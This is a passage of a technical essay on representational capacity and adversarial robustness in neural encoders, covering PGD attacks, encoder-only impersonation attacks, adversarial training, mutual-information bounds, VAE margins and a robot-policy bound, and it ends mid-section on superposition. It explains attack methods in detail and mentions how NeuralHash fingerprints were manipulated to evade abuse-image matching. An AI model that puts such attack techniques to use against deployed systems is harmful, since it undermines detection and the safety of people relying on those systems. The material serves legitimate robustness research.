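# Representational capacity and adversarial robustness in neural encoders

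## What encoders are, how they are attacked, and what capacity means

A neural encoder is a neural network that maps an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. This vector is the input's representation. Other programs use it instead of the raw pixels or sound samples, for tasks such as image search, photo sorting and detecting copied pictures. As with other neural networks, someone can change an encoder's output a great deal by changing its input very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and they call a network adversarially robust if such alterations have little effect on its output.

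An encoder that represents more might be easier to disrupt, since it has more distinctions to preserve. This hypothesis is hard to test because people use "capacity" to mean at least four different things, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

### One encoder, many applications

Developers often train encoders without labels. A common method pulls together the representations of two altered copies of the same picture and pushes apart those of different pictures. This training isn't tied to a particular task, so the same representation can later be used for a classifier, a search index or an object detector. Developers also share encoders because training one on a very large dataset is expensive, while fitting a small classifier on top of a finished one is cheap. Zhou, Hu and colleagues, in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, point to encoders that Google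 and Meta have released publicly (SimCLR and MoCo) and to others that companies offer as a paid service.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on an encoder's representations while the encoder stays frozen. The probe can only weigh and add coordinates, so its accuracy shows what information the representation already holds in a simple, readable form. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) reports accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, of 67% for a probe on MOCOv2, an encoder trained without labels, and 74% for a network of the same design trained with labels. A low score does not prove that the information is missing, because it may be present in a form that no linear classifier can pick out.

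### The perturbation budget and the PGD attack

Any claim about robustness must specify a limit on the attacker. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the change δ that the attacker may make to the input, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure size. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is its largest absolute entry, so every pixel value may change by up to ε. In the ℓ2 norm, the size is the ordinary length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), so the more one pixel changes, the less the others may change.

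The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms permit quite different attacks. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. A common ℓ∞ budget for it is 8/255, which lets an attacker change every number by up to eight brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing every number by the full amount gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. A common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which the attacker can use to change one number by half its range or every number by slightly more than two levels.

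The standard attack within such a budget is projected gradient descent on the input, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick. Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, θ for the network's weights and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For an ℓ∞ budget each step is

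$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The step uses only the gradient's sign because, when each pixel may move by at most α, the loss rises fastest (to a first approximation) if every pixel moves the full α in its own direction. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to length α. The projection Π replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it.

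For the ℓ∞ norm, that projection clips each pixel separately to its own permitted interval. This gives the nearest permitted point because the squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel. For example, a pixel of brightness 100 with a budget of 8 can range from 92 to 108. With steps of 2 and a gradient that stays positive, it reaches 108 after four steps; the fifth would take it to 110, and clipping returns it to 108. A pixel that starts at 252 can only rise to 255, the maximum brightness. An ℓ2 budget limits all the pixels jointly, so the projection shrinks the whole change by the factor ε/‖δ‖ whenever its length exceeds ε.

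PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted change, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The attack ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

### Attacking the encoder without the classifier

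An encoder outputs no label, so there is no classification loss to raise. Petrov and Kwiatkowska replace the loss with a distance d between representations. To make an input x pass for some target input x′, the attacker steps downhill on that distance:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left[\hat{x}_{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla d(f(\hat{x}_{t}), f(x'))\right)\right]\right)$$

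Here f is the encoder, and the outer clip keeps pixel values in their legal range. Changing the sign to a plus and replacing f(x′) with f(x) makes the same procedure push the representation away from its original value. This version must start from a slightly randomised input, because the distance at x itself is zero and has no useful gradient.

This is enough to fool a private classifier, in what Petrov and Kwiatkowska call an impersonation attack. The attacker can download the encoder f but has no access to the company's classifier g, which takes f(x) as input and outputs g(f(x)). If the attacker gets f(x̂) to equal f(x′), then g must return the same answer for both inputs, whatever g is. In practice the two representations only come close, and the attack works when g does not separate them. On photographs of cats and dogs, attacks that used only the MOCOv2 encoder fooled a linear probe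 63% of the time after 10 steps and 76% of the time after 50. A particular wrong answer among hundreds would presumably be harder to hit, since with two classes any error counts as success.

Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker less to work with. Their attacker has the encoder but neither its training data nor any idea of the later task, and must find one fixed perturbation to add to every image. They tested fourteen kinds of label-free encoder. For the versions trained on CIFAR-10, the average success rate over eight combinations of datasets ran from 61% to 88%, depending on the encoder. (Success here means any wrong answer, which is a lower bar than impersonation.)

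*Understanding Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025) describes attacks on a real encoder, NeuralHash, which Apple designed to turn photographs into short fingerprints for comparison with a database of known child abuse images. Soon after its release, researchers showed that imperceptible changes to an image could manipulate its fingerprint. An offender could therefore prevent an illegal picture from being matched, and a malicious sender could give a harmless picture the fingerprint of an illegal one.

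### What robustness costs a classifier

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within a stated budget. Nobody can try every permitted change, so published robust accuracies are measured against particular attacks, and a better attack can only lower them. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, one CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when a PGD variant suited to its unusual design replaced the standard test.

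The main defence is adversarial training, which means training on inputs that have been attacked during training. Formally it looks for weights that minimise the average worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

At each update, PGD approximates the inner maximum by attacking the current batch of images, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to do better on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per update for CIFAR-10, which takes roughly eight times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. Their large network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% against a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255.

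Both numbers have improved since. The leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench as of April 2026 has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, using 300 million synthetic training images. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which also estimates that robust accuracy on this benchmark will level off near 90%. Humans score about the same, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. Robust models still lose clean accuracy, though. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget to 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes. About half of those comparisons use a similar design rather than the same one. When only exact matches are counted, the average loss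 is 4 to 14 points.

The argument over whether the loss is unavoidable is older. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task where it is unavoidable. One strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many weak features each lean very slightly towards the label. Averaging the weak features gives over 99% clean accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each of them by twice its lean reverses the average. The paper proves that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary mistakes and correctly classified inputs within ε of the decision boundary, and introduces TRADES, a training method with an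 adjustable weight between the two. In reply, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured real image sets and found the classes far apart. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images of different classes are 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, about seven times the usual budget. The paper proves that classes this far apart always admit a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. But its construction needs the distance from an input to every possible member of each class, so it shows that such a classifier exists but not how to train one.

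All of these arguments assume a fixed label, which a general-purpose encoder does not have. The weak features in the example of Tsipras and colleagues are a liability for one particular prediction, but they may be the only evidence for something a later user wants to predict. The boundary error of Zhang and colleagues requires a decision boundary, which a representation lacks until someone trains a classifier on it. Separation between classes does not help either, since two inputs that a future user must tell apart may differ by less than the budget. For an encoder, the relevant quantities are how far an attack can move the representation, which label-free measures try to capture, and how much the encoder has to keep distinct, which is its capacity.

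### Four senses of capacity

Capacity can be measured in bits as the mutual information between the input X and the representation Z, I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), which is the uncertainty about the input before the representation is known minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. If sixteen pictures are equally likely, a representation that identifies the right one carries 4 bits, and one that only narrows the choice to four carries 2 bits. For a noiseless encoder with continuous outputs, the formula generally gives infinity, so a figure in bits means little without a stated noise level or rounding rule.

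One can instead count features, which are properties of the input, such as stripes or a particular voice, that can be told apart in the representation. The count depends on how the representation is read, usually with a linear readout that has one direction per feature. A representation can have more features than coordinates if the feature directions are not all at right angles, an arrangement called superposition.

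Effective dimension describes how many directions the representations really spread out in. One runs many inputs through the encoder, computes the covariance matrix of the resulting vectors and takes its eigenvalues λᵢ, which are the variances along its principal directions. The participation ratio is then

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

With two eigenvalues of 5 and 5, the ratio is 100/50 = 2. With 9 and 1, the total variance is the same, but the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variance lies along one direction. The ratio measures only variance, so a direction that varies little contributes little to it, even if that direction carries important information.

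Mądry and colleagues use "capacity" to mean network size, measured by the number of weights or the width of the layers, and their experiments suggest that more of it helps. They trained networks of increasing size on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Small networks that could learn the digits from clean images gave the same answer for every image after adversarial training, while larger ones learned to resist the attack. Their explanation is that a boundary has to be more complicated to keep a whole box of permitted changes around each image on the correct side than to separate only the images themselves. Other factors also matter, since the 2024 scaling study gained a point of robust accuracy over the previous best method with a model a third as large and the same training compute.

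These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose sixteen equally likely pictures differ in four yes-or-no properties: large or small, dark or light, round or square, striped or plain. A "switches" encoder has two coordinates, each −1 or +1, that record size and darkness. It discards shape and pattern. A "dial" encoder also has two coordinates. The first takes sixteen evenly spaced values from −1 to +1, one for each picture, with all the large pictures in the upper half. The second is always 0.

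| | Switches | Dial |
|---|---|---|
| Bits about the input | 2 | 4 |
| Properties a single linear threshold can read | 2 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 1 |
| Smallest gap between two different representations | 2 | 0.13 |

Replacing the switches with the dial doubles the bits and halves both the number of readable features and the effective dimension. The table omits network size because a tiny network or an enormous one could compute either code. The bottom row concerns robustness. A push of 0.07 can move a dial representation closer to its neighbour's value than to its own, while a switch has to move by more than 1 before it reads as its opposite. Whether an attacker can cause such a push depends on how strongly the encoder amplifies small changes in the input, which none of the four capacities determines.

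## Capacity in bits: a two-channel encoder, then trained networks

In a linear encoder, one can calculate exactly how many bits the representation carries and how far an attack can move it. The example below, with two inputs and two gains, illustrates how many bits are lost when amplification is limited, and how much that loss depends on assumptions that real networks need not satisfy. Its numbers are the author's own calculations, not a published result.

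### Two Gaussian channels

Suppose the input consists of two independent numbers, X₁ and X₂, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around zero. X₁ has variance 4 and X₂ has variance 1. The encoder multiplies each input by a gain, and random noise with variance 1 enters when someone reads the result:

$$Z_1 = w_1X_1 + N_1, \qquad Z_2 = w_2X_2 + N_2$$

With unlimited gains the encoder could drown out the noise completely, so assume that w₁² + w₂² is at most 2.

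The variance of Z₁ is 4w₁² + 1. For someone who already knows X₁, only the noise variance of 1 remains. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, and the constant cancels on subtraction, so the first channel carries ½log₂(1 + 4w₁²) bits. The channels are independent, so their information adds up:

$$I = \tfrac12\log_2(1+4w_1^2) + \tfrac12\log_2(1+w_2^2)$$

If an attacker changes the input by δ, with ℓ2 length at most ε, the representation moves by (w₁δ₁, w₂δ₂). The attacker can move it farthest by changing only the input to the channel with the larger gain, by the full ε. The representation then moves by ε times that gain. The larger gain is the spectral norm of the encoder's matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a linear encoder, it is also the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change.

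With both gains at 1, the encoder carries 1.161 + 0.5 = 1.661 bits, and the worst shift is ε. This isn't the most informative choice. At the optimum, moving a little of the squared-gain allowance from one channel to the other must make no difference, so the two derivatives are equal:

$$\frac{4}{1+4w_1^2} = \frac{1}{1+w_2^2}$$

This gives w₁² − w₂² = 0.75. Since the squares add up to 2, w₁² = 1.375 and w₂² = 0.625. Gradient steps reach the same point. The information rises to 1.700 bits, and the worst shift rises by 17% because the larger gain is now √1.375 ≈ 1.173. Amplifying the input with more variance adds more information, but it also lets a perturbation of the same size shift the encoder's output further.

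Going from the optimum back to equal gains cuts the worst shift by 15% and loses only 0.04 bits of capacity. Compared with the equal-gain case, capping both gains at 0.5 halves the worst shift but reduces capacity by exactly 1 bit, to 0.661 bits. The loss is exactly 1 bit because the terms inside the logarithms fall from 5 and 2 to 2 and 1.25, so their product falls by a factor of four, and half of log₂4 is 1.

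### The price of the cap

Let s be the largest gain allowed, and let I(s) be the most information available under that cap. The derivative of I(s) is the cap's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable value of the objective improves as the constraint is relaxed.

When s is above 1.173 the cap has no effect and its price is zero. Between 1 and 1.173 the best encoder sets w₁ = s and gives the rest of the allowance to the other channel, so w₂² = 2 − s². Below 1 both gains equal s, and part of the allowance goes unused. Differentiating gives

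$$\lambda(s) = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\frac{4s}{1+4s^2} - \frac{s}{3-s^2}\right) \quad \text{for } 1 < s < 1.173$$

$$\lambda(s) = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\frac{4s}{1+4s^2} + \frac{s}{1+s^2}\right) \quad \text{for } s < 1$$

| Largest gain allowed, s | Best w₁² and w₂² | Information (bits) | Price (bits per unit of gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.173 or more | 1.375, 0.625 | 1.700 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.21, 0.79 | 1.693 | 0.20 |
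| 1 | 1, 1 | 1.661 | 0.43 just above, 1.88 just below |
| 0.75 | 0.5625, 0.5625 | 1.172 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.661 | 2.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625, 0.0625 | 0.205 | 1.49 |

As the cap tightens, the rate of capacity loss jumps at s = 1 because the second channel can no longer take up the gain removed from the first. The minus sign in the formula represents this transfer of gain when s is above 1. Below that point, tightening the cap weakens both channels. The rate of loss peaks at about 2.06 near s = 0.62, then declines because a representation that is mostly noise has little capacity left to lose.

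### What the example hides

The first hidden assumption is that the noise is fixed. If its standard deviation were halved, gains of 0.5 would again carry the full 1.661 bits, and the worst shift would be half as large with no loss of capacity. Saying that an attack moves a representation by 0.5 therefore means very little unless we compare the shift with the noise, or with the distances between representations that a later task must distinguish.

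The example also holds the number of channels fixed. Suppose the input has six more independent components, each with variance 1, and the encoder reads all eight with a gain of 0.5. The squared gains still add up to 2. Each new channel adds 0.161 bits, bringing the total to 1.627 bits, almost as much as two channels carried with gains of 1. Yet the spectral norm is only 0.5, so the worst shift stays halved. The new channels are at right angles to the old ones, so an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget gains nothing by spreading it over them.

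Whether this avoids the tradeoff depends on the attacker's norm. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every component by ε at once, so the worst shift becomes ε√(w₁² + w₂² + …). That is 1.41ε both for two channels with gains of 1 and for eight channels with gains of 0.5. So even in a linear encoder, more bits means less robustness only when the noise level, the set of channels and the norm are fixed.

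### Worst-case mutual information in trained networks

A deep network has no single gain, since its sensitivity changes from one input to the next. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, avoided the problem by asking how much information an attack can destroy, instead of how far it can move the representation. They define the representation vulnerability of an encoder g as

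$$\mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g) = \sup_{X'}\left[I(X;g(X)) - I(X';g(X'))\right]$$

X is the random input, and X′ is what it becomes when an attacker moves each input by at most ε. The supremum (in effect, the maximum) is over all such attacks. Vulnerability is never negative and requires no labels. It also doesn't change when the whole representation is multiplied by a constant, so an encoder can't appear more robust just by shrinking every output.

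A one-number encoder shows how an attack can destroy information. The inputs come from two equally likely Gaussian classes centred on opposite points, and the encoder g outputs +1 or −1 depending on which side of a plane through the origin the input falls. The two outputs are equally likely, so the output carries 1 bit. An attacker who pushes inputs near the plane to the positive side makes +1 more common and the output more predictable, so it carries less than 1 bit. An attack that only swapped the two outputs would leave the information at 1 bit, but an attacker able to do that could also push every input to the same side and reduce the information to zero.

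For this case Zhu and colleagues relate vulnerability to the adversarial gap, the difference between clean and robust accuracy for the best classifier on top of the encoder. With a gap of AG, vulnerability lies between 1 − H₂(½ − AG/2) and 1 − H₂(½ − AG), where H₂ is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no variable. (The paper prints these limits in the opposite order, which cannot be right because the lower limit would exceed the upper.) A gap of 20 percentage points, a serious loss of accuracy, thus corresponds to a vulnerability of only 0.03 to 0.12 bits.

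Their main theorem applies to any encoder and any later classifier h, provided that the classes are equally likely. Let |Y| be the number of classes. The adversarial risk, which is one minus robust accuracy, satisfies

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_\varepsilon(h\circ g) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(X;g(X)) - \mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g) + \log 2}{\log |Y|}$$

The proof starts from the fact that the true label can influence the prediction only through the attacked input and then its representation. Processing can't create information (the data processing inequality), so the prediction contains at most I(X′; g(X′)) of information about the label. Fano's inequality then gives a minimum error rate for choosing among |Y| equally likely labels with that much information. Choosing the attack that leaves the least information gives the theorem, because the first two terms of the numerator equal the information left after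 that attack.

The theorem sets an upper bound on robust accuracy but no lower bound. High worst-case information is necessary for robustness but far from sufficient. An encoder that copies its input loses no information, so the theorem barely limits its robust accuracy, yet attacks defeat ordinary classifiers trained on raw pixels.

### Estimating and training for it

Zhu and colleagues turned the definition into a training objective:

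$$\max_g \; I(X;g(X)) - \beta\,\mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g)$$

With β = 0 this is ordinary information maximisation, an established way to train encoders without labels. A larger β lowers vulnerability but may also lower the information the encoder carries on clean inputs. β acts as a penalty weight, as λ did in the two-channel example, except that here the developer fixes the weight and accepts whatever vulnerability results. The experiments use β = 1, where the clean information cancels and the objective is to maximise I(X′; g(X′)) under the worst attack.

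Nobody can compute that quantity for images directly, because it depends on an unknown distribution. The authors use a neural estimator called MINE, which trains a second network T to score pairs of inputs and representations:

$$\hat I = \sup_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[T(x,z)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\left[e^{T(x,z)}\right]$$

T does well if it gives high scores to images paired with their own representations and low scores to images paired with other images' representations. To estimate the worst case, the procedure alternates between improving T and running PGD on the images to lower the estimate, within each image's budget. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because a limited T tends to underestimate the information, while an imperfect attack leaves more of it than the worst attack would.

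Zhu and colleagues first measured existing CIFAR-10 classifiers of several designs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used each network's ten final class scores as its representation. Networks with lower vulnerability had smaller adversarial gaps. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because the class scores are one step away from the prediction.

They also compared the theorem's ceiling with measured accuracy. For ordinary networks, the estimated worst-case information was close to zero nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), and so was robust accuracy. The ceiling was still about 30%, compared with 10% for guessing, because the log 2 term alone contributes 0.693/2.303 with ten classes. For adversarially trained networks, the ceilings were around 75% and measured robust accuracy was around 50%. The best of them, a DenseNet121, kept 1.08 nats under attack, which gives a ceiling of 77.0%. The authors consider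 the ceiling reasonably tight, but a gap of about 25 points leaves a lot for factors other than the number of bits to explain.

In the training experiments, the encoder produced 64 numbers per image and never saw a label. The authors then trained a small two-layer classifier on top, either ordinarily or adversarially. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Encoder training | Classifier training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
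|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information maximisation | Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary information maximisation | Adversarial | 29.8% | 15.1% |
| Worst-case information maximisation | Ordinary | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| Worst-case information maximisation | Adversarial | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| Whole network trained with labels | Ordinary | 86.3% | 0.1% |
| Whole network trained with labels | Adversarial | 70.7% | 40.5% |

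In the second row, adversarial training of the classifier on a fragile encoder halved clean accuracy and still gave only 15.1% accuracy under attack. The same classifier on the worst-case encoder had about twice the robust accuracy and far higher clean accuracy. This supports the claim that some of the vulnerability is in the representation, where no later classifier can repair it.

Robustness did not always reduce clean accuracy. With an ordinary classifier, the worst-case encoder beat the standard one on clean CIFAR-10 images, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised clean accuracy from 50.2% to 74.3%. On MNIST the two were nearly equal, at 96.7% and 97.0%. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the information in robust representations generalises better to new images, which would matter more on the harder datasets. But these label-free encoders were weak to begin with,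 so both numbers had plenty of room to rise.

On MNIST, the method also had much lower robust accuracy than training with labels (60.6% against 95.7%), with adversarially trained classifiers in both cases. The CIFAR-10 attacks took only seven steps, so a stronger attack could lower the robust accuracies in the table. The paper says that its models are not strongly robust.

### When the true number of bits is infinite

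The mutual information in these formulas is infinite for most networks. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) proves this whenever the input and the representation are both continuous and the input determines the representation exactly. The proof divides the representation's range into bins of width Δ. The input determines the bin however narrow the bins are, so each halving of Δ adds about one bit per dimension, without limit. The mutual information in the two-channel example also grows without limit as its noise shrinks to zero.

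*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves a similar theorem for networks with several common activation functions. It concludes that if the true mutual information is always infinite, a finite estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the mutual information itself.

One reply is that computers store images with finite precision, so there are only finitely many possible inputs. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) adopts this assumption, which keeps the information finite but does not make it useful for comparing encoders. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that with discrete inputs, many deterministic networks have the same mutual information whatever their weights. These networks give different inputs different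 outputs, so they retain all the information about the input, even if the outputs differ only in the last decimal place.

If an encoder never maps two inputs to exactly the same output, then I(X′; g(X′)) is the entropy of X′, which doesn't depend on g, so all such encoders would have the same representation vulnerability. The differences that Zhu and colleagues measured must therefore come from the limits of the estimator. Their numbers reflect how well a network of modest size can match images with representations, which is sensible to measure because later classifiers are also networks of modest size. But the theorem is about true mutual information, so applying it to an estimate gives only a plausible indicator, and the 77.0% "ceiling" isn't a proven limit. The accuracies in the table don't depend on any of this, because Zhu and colleagues measured them by attacking the classifiers.

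A rounding rule or a noise level makes the capacity in bits finite, and the choice of rule or level is less arbitrary when the noise is part of how the encoder works.

### Variational autoencoders, where the noise is real

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a pair of networks. The encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each coordinate, then draws the representation at random from that Gaussian. A decoder tries to reconstruct the input from the draw. Training rewards good reconstructions and penalises the encoder when its Gaussians differ from a fixed reference distribution, the prior. The average penalty is an upper limit on the mutual information between input and representation, so here a finite number of bits has a clear meaning. (Someone who keeps only μ(x) and discards the noise is back in the deterministic case.)

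Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, asked how large an input change such a system can tolerate. They needed a new definition because reconstructions vary at random and have no labels to flip. They call the model r-robust to a change if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to fall within distance r of the original noiseless one. The margin R(x) is the size below which every ℓ2 change passes this test. Their main theorem is

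$$R(x) \;\ge\; \frac{\left(\min_i \sigma_i(x)\right)\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J(x)\|_F}$$

apart from terms that vanish for small changes. J is the Jacobian of μ, the matrix of derivatives that states how fast each coordinate of the mean responds to each input value. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The number p is the chance that encoder noise alone keeps the reconstruction within r, and Φ⁻¹ converts that chance into standard deviations of a Gaussian.

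The proof starts with a probability p above one half. An input change shifts the distribution of possible representations, and the probability falls as more of the distribution enters regions that decode badly. In the worst case, the boundary of these regions is flat and perpendicular to the direction in which the distribution is narrowest, and a shift of min σᵢ · Φ⁻¹(p) reduces the probability to one half. Dividing this shift by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian converts it into a change of the input. The spectral norm would also work, and would give an equal or larger guarantee because it never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

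More noise and a smaller Jacobian therefore both help, but only while p stays high. The two-channel encoder illustrates this (the arithmetic is again the author's own). If a decoder divides each output by its gain, then with gains of 1 and r = 2, the noise alone stays within r with probability p = 0.865, and the theorem guarantees a margin of 0.78. Halving the gains halves the Jacobian, but the decoder now doubles the noise, so p falls to 0.39 and the model fails the test even without an attack. Camuto and colleagues likewise note that beyond some level, extra noise ruins both the reconstructions and robustness.

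Their experiments used small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. On MNIST they added a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's standard deviation during training, and the measured margin grew with the constant. But reconstructions of the same input also scattered more widely, so the smallest r for which the models passed the test at all grew too. They didn't run the matching experiment on the Jacobian, because penalising it directly made the models worse at generating images.

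A second set of experiments multiplied the VAE's penalty by a factor β, so that a larger β penalizes information more heavily. (This is a different β from the weight in Zhu and colleagues' objective.) Across β values of 0.1, 1 and 10, models with larger β had larger margins and resisted attacks better. The theory predicts that noise will rise with β and that, in the limit of very large β, the encoder will output the prior and carry no information about the input. The Jacobian's role is less clear, because the paper's main results show its norm falling as β rises, as predicted, while captions in the appendix describe it as rising. Still, these experiments are the closest that trained networks come to the two-channel curve, since penalizing information more heavily increased robustness until the reconstructions broke down. The experiments tracked margins and noise rather than bits, so they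 can't show how much robustness is gained for each bit given up.

Noise also can't protect an encoder on inputs where training never constrained it. *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* argues that the VAE objective fails to control the encoder away from the training data, which can lead to extreme errors in the representation. An attacked image may well be such an input. The paper proposes perturbing training examples and penalising the encoder if their representations change. This improved accuracy under attack on later tasks, and training the encoder required no labels.

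### A bound for robot policies

The most recent attempt to state the trade-off in bits concerns vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's next movement. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, claims that such a model must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget. Let A\* be the action a human expert would take, A the model's action on the clean image X, and Ã its action on the attacked image X̃ = X + δ. Theorem 1 is

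$$\underbrace{I(A^*;A)}_{\text{Cap}} + \underbrace{I(A;\tilde A) - I(A;\delta)}_{\text{Rob}} \;\le\; H(A^*) + I(X;\tilde X)$$

Capability is the mutual information between the model's action and the expert's. Robustness is the mutual information between the clean and attacked actions, minus the mutual information between the clean action and the attack. The right-hand side is the uncertainty in the expert's action plus the information about the clean image that remains after the attack.

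The inequality is correct, but it doesn't establish a trade-off. The proof shows separately that Cap is at most H(A\*) and Rob is at most I(X; X̃), then adds the two limits. It doesn't show that one term must fall when the other rises. In Tai's own example of equality, the right action is to copy the image and the disturbance is independent of the image, so a model that copies its input reaches both limits at once.

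The measured values are also far below the limit. Tai tested OpenVLA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on LIBERO's four groups of simulated manipulation tasks, with PGD budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Cap was between 2.68 and 9.04 nats and Rob between 0.88 and 1.53. The right-hand side was in the thousands, for example about 3,900 nats at a budget of 8/255. Measuring the surviving information after the model's image encoder instead of in the pixels reduced the right-hand side at that budget to between 86 and 142 nats.

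Even those totals are uncertain. Tai computes them by summing ½log(1 + λᵢ/σ²) over the principal directions of the data, where λᵢ is the variance along a direction and σ² is the variance of the disturbance. This is the two-channel formula extended to many more channels. The sum is an upper limit when the disturbance is independent Gaussian noise, but PGD computes its disturbance from the image, and an attacked image may still identify the original exactly. The true right-hand side of Theorem 1 could therefore be larger, in which case the theorem would still hold but its bound would be even looser.

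A separate inequality, Rob ≤ Cap, looks more informative because both sides are small. For this comparison Tai redefines Cap as the entropy of the model's own clean actions, without reference to an expert. Mutual information between two variables can never exceed the entropy of either, so the inequality holds for every model, good or bad. Tai checked it in 144 combinations of model, task group, attack budget and random seed:

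| Model | Cap (nats) | Rob (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.54 | 0.88–1.53 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous actions | 18.11–21.25 | 1.70–2.87 |
| SmolVLA, a smaller model that generates actions from random noise | 18.14–21.56 | 1.62–2.45 |

There were no violations, and Tai reports slack of between 6.0 and 19.3 nats. Part of that slack arises because each action coordinate is sorted into 256 bins for Cap but only 16 for Rob. Coarser bins discard information, which lowers Rob. A violation would have meant that the estimates were wrong. Finding none shows that they satisfy a basic identity, but doesn't settle whether capable models have to be fragile. Even OpenVLA's highest measured Rob could grow almost fivefold, with Cap unchanged, before reaching the limit set by the inequality. If anything, Cap and Rob rise together across the three models.

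It is also doubtful whether Rob measures robustness in the ordinary sense. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, Rob rose slightly, from 1.26 to 1.46 nats, as the attack grew stronger, while the robot's success fell from five of six attempts to none. An adversarially fine-tuned version of OpenVLA had Rob values between 0.08 and 0.21, far below those of the undefended model. The choice of estimator affects the results even more than the choice of model. On the same data, the binned estimate of Cap was 24 to 130 times the MINE estimate. MINE also gave negative values for I(A; Ã) in all 48 OpenVLA tests, although mutual information cannot be negative.

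## Features packed into too few dimensions

One can also measure capacity by counting features. This avoids the difficulties of estimating mutual information but requires knowing what the features are. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a task whose features are specified in advance. They argue that fitting more features into a representation than it has dimensions is enough to make a network vulnerable to attack.

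### Superposition and interference

Suppose that a representation h is a sum of feature directions, h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. Each direction vᵢ is a vector of length 1, and the activation aᵢ states how strongly feature i is present in the input. To read out feature j, one projects h onto its direction:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the value the reader wants. The sum is interference, the effect of the other active features on this readout.

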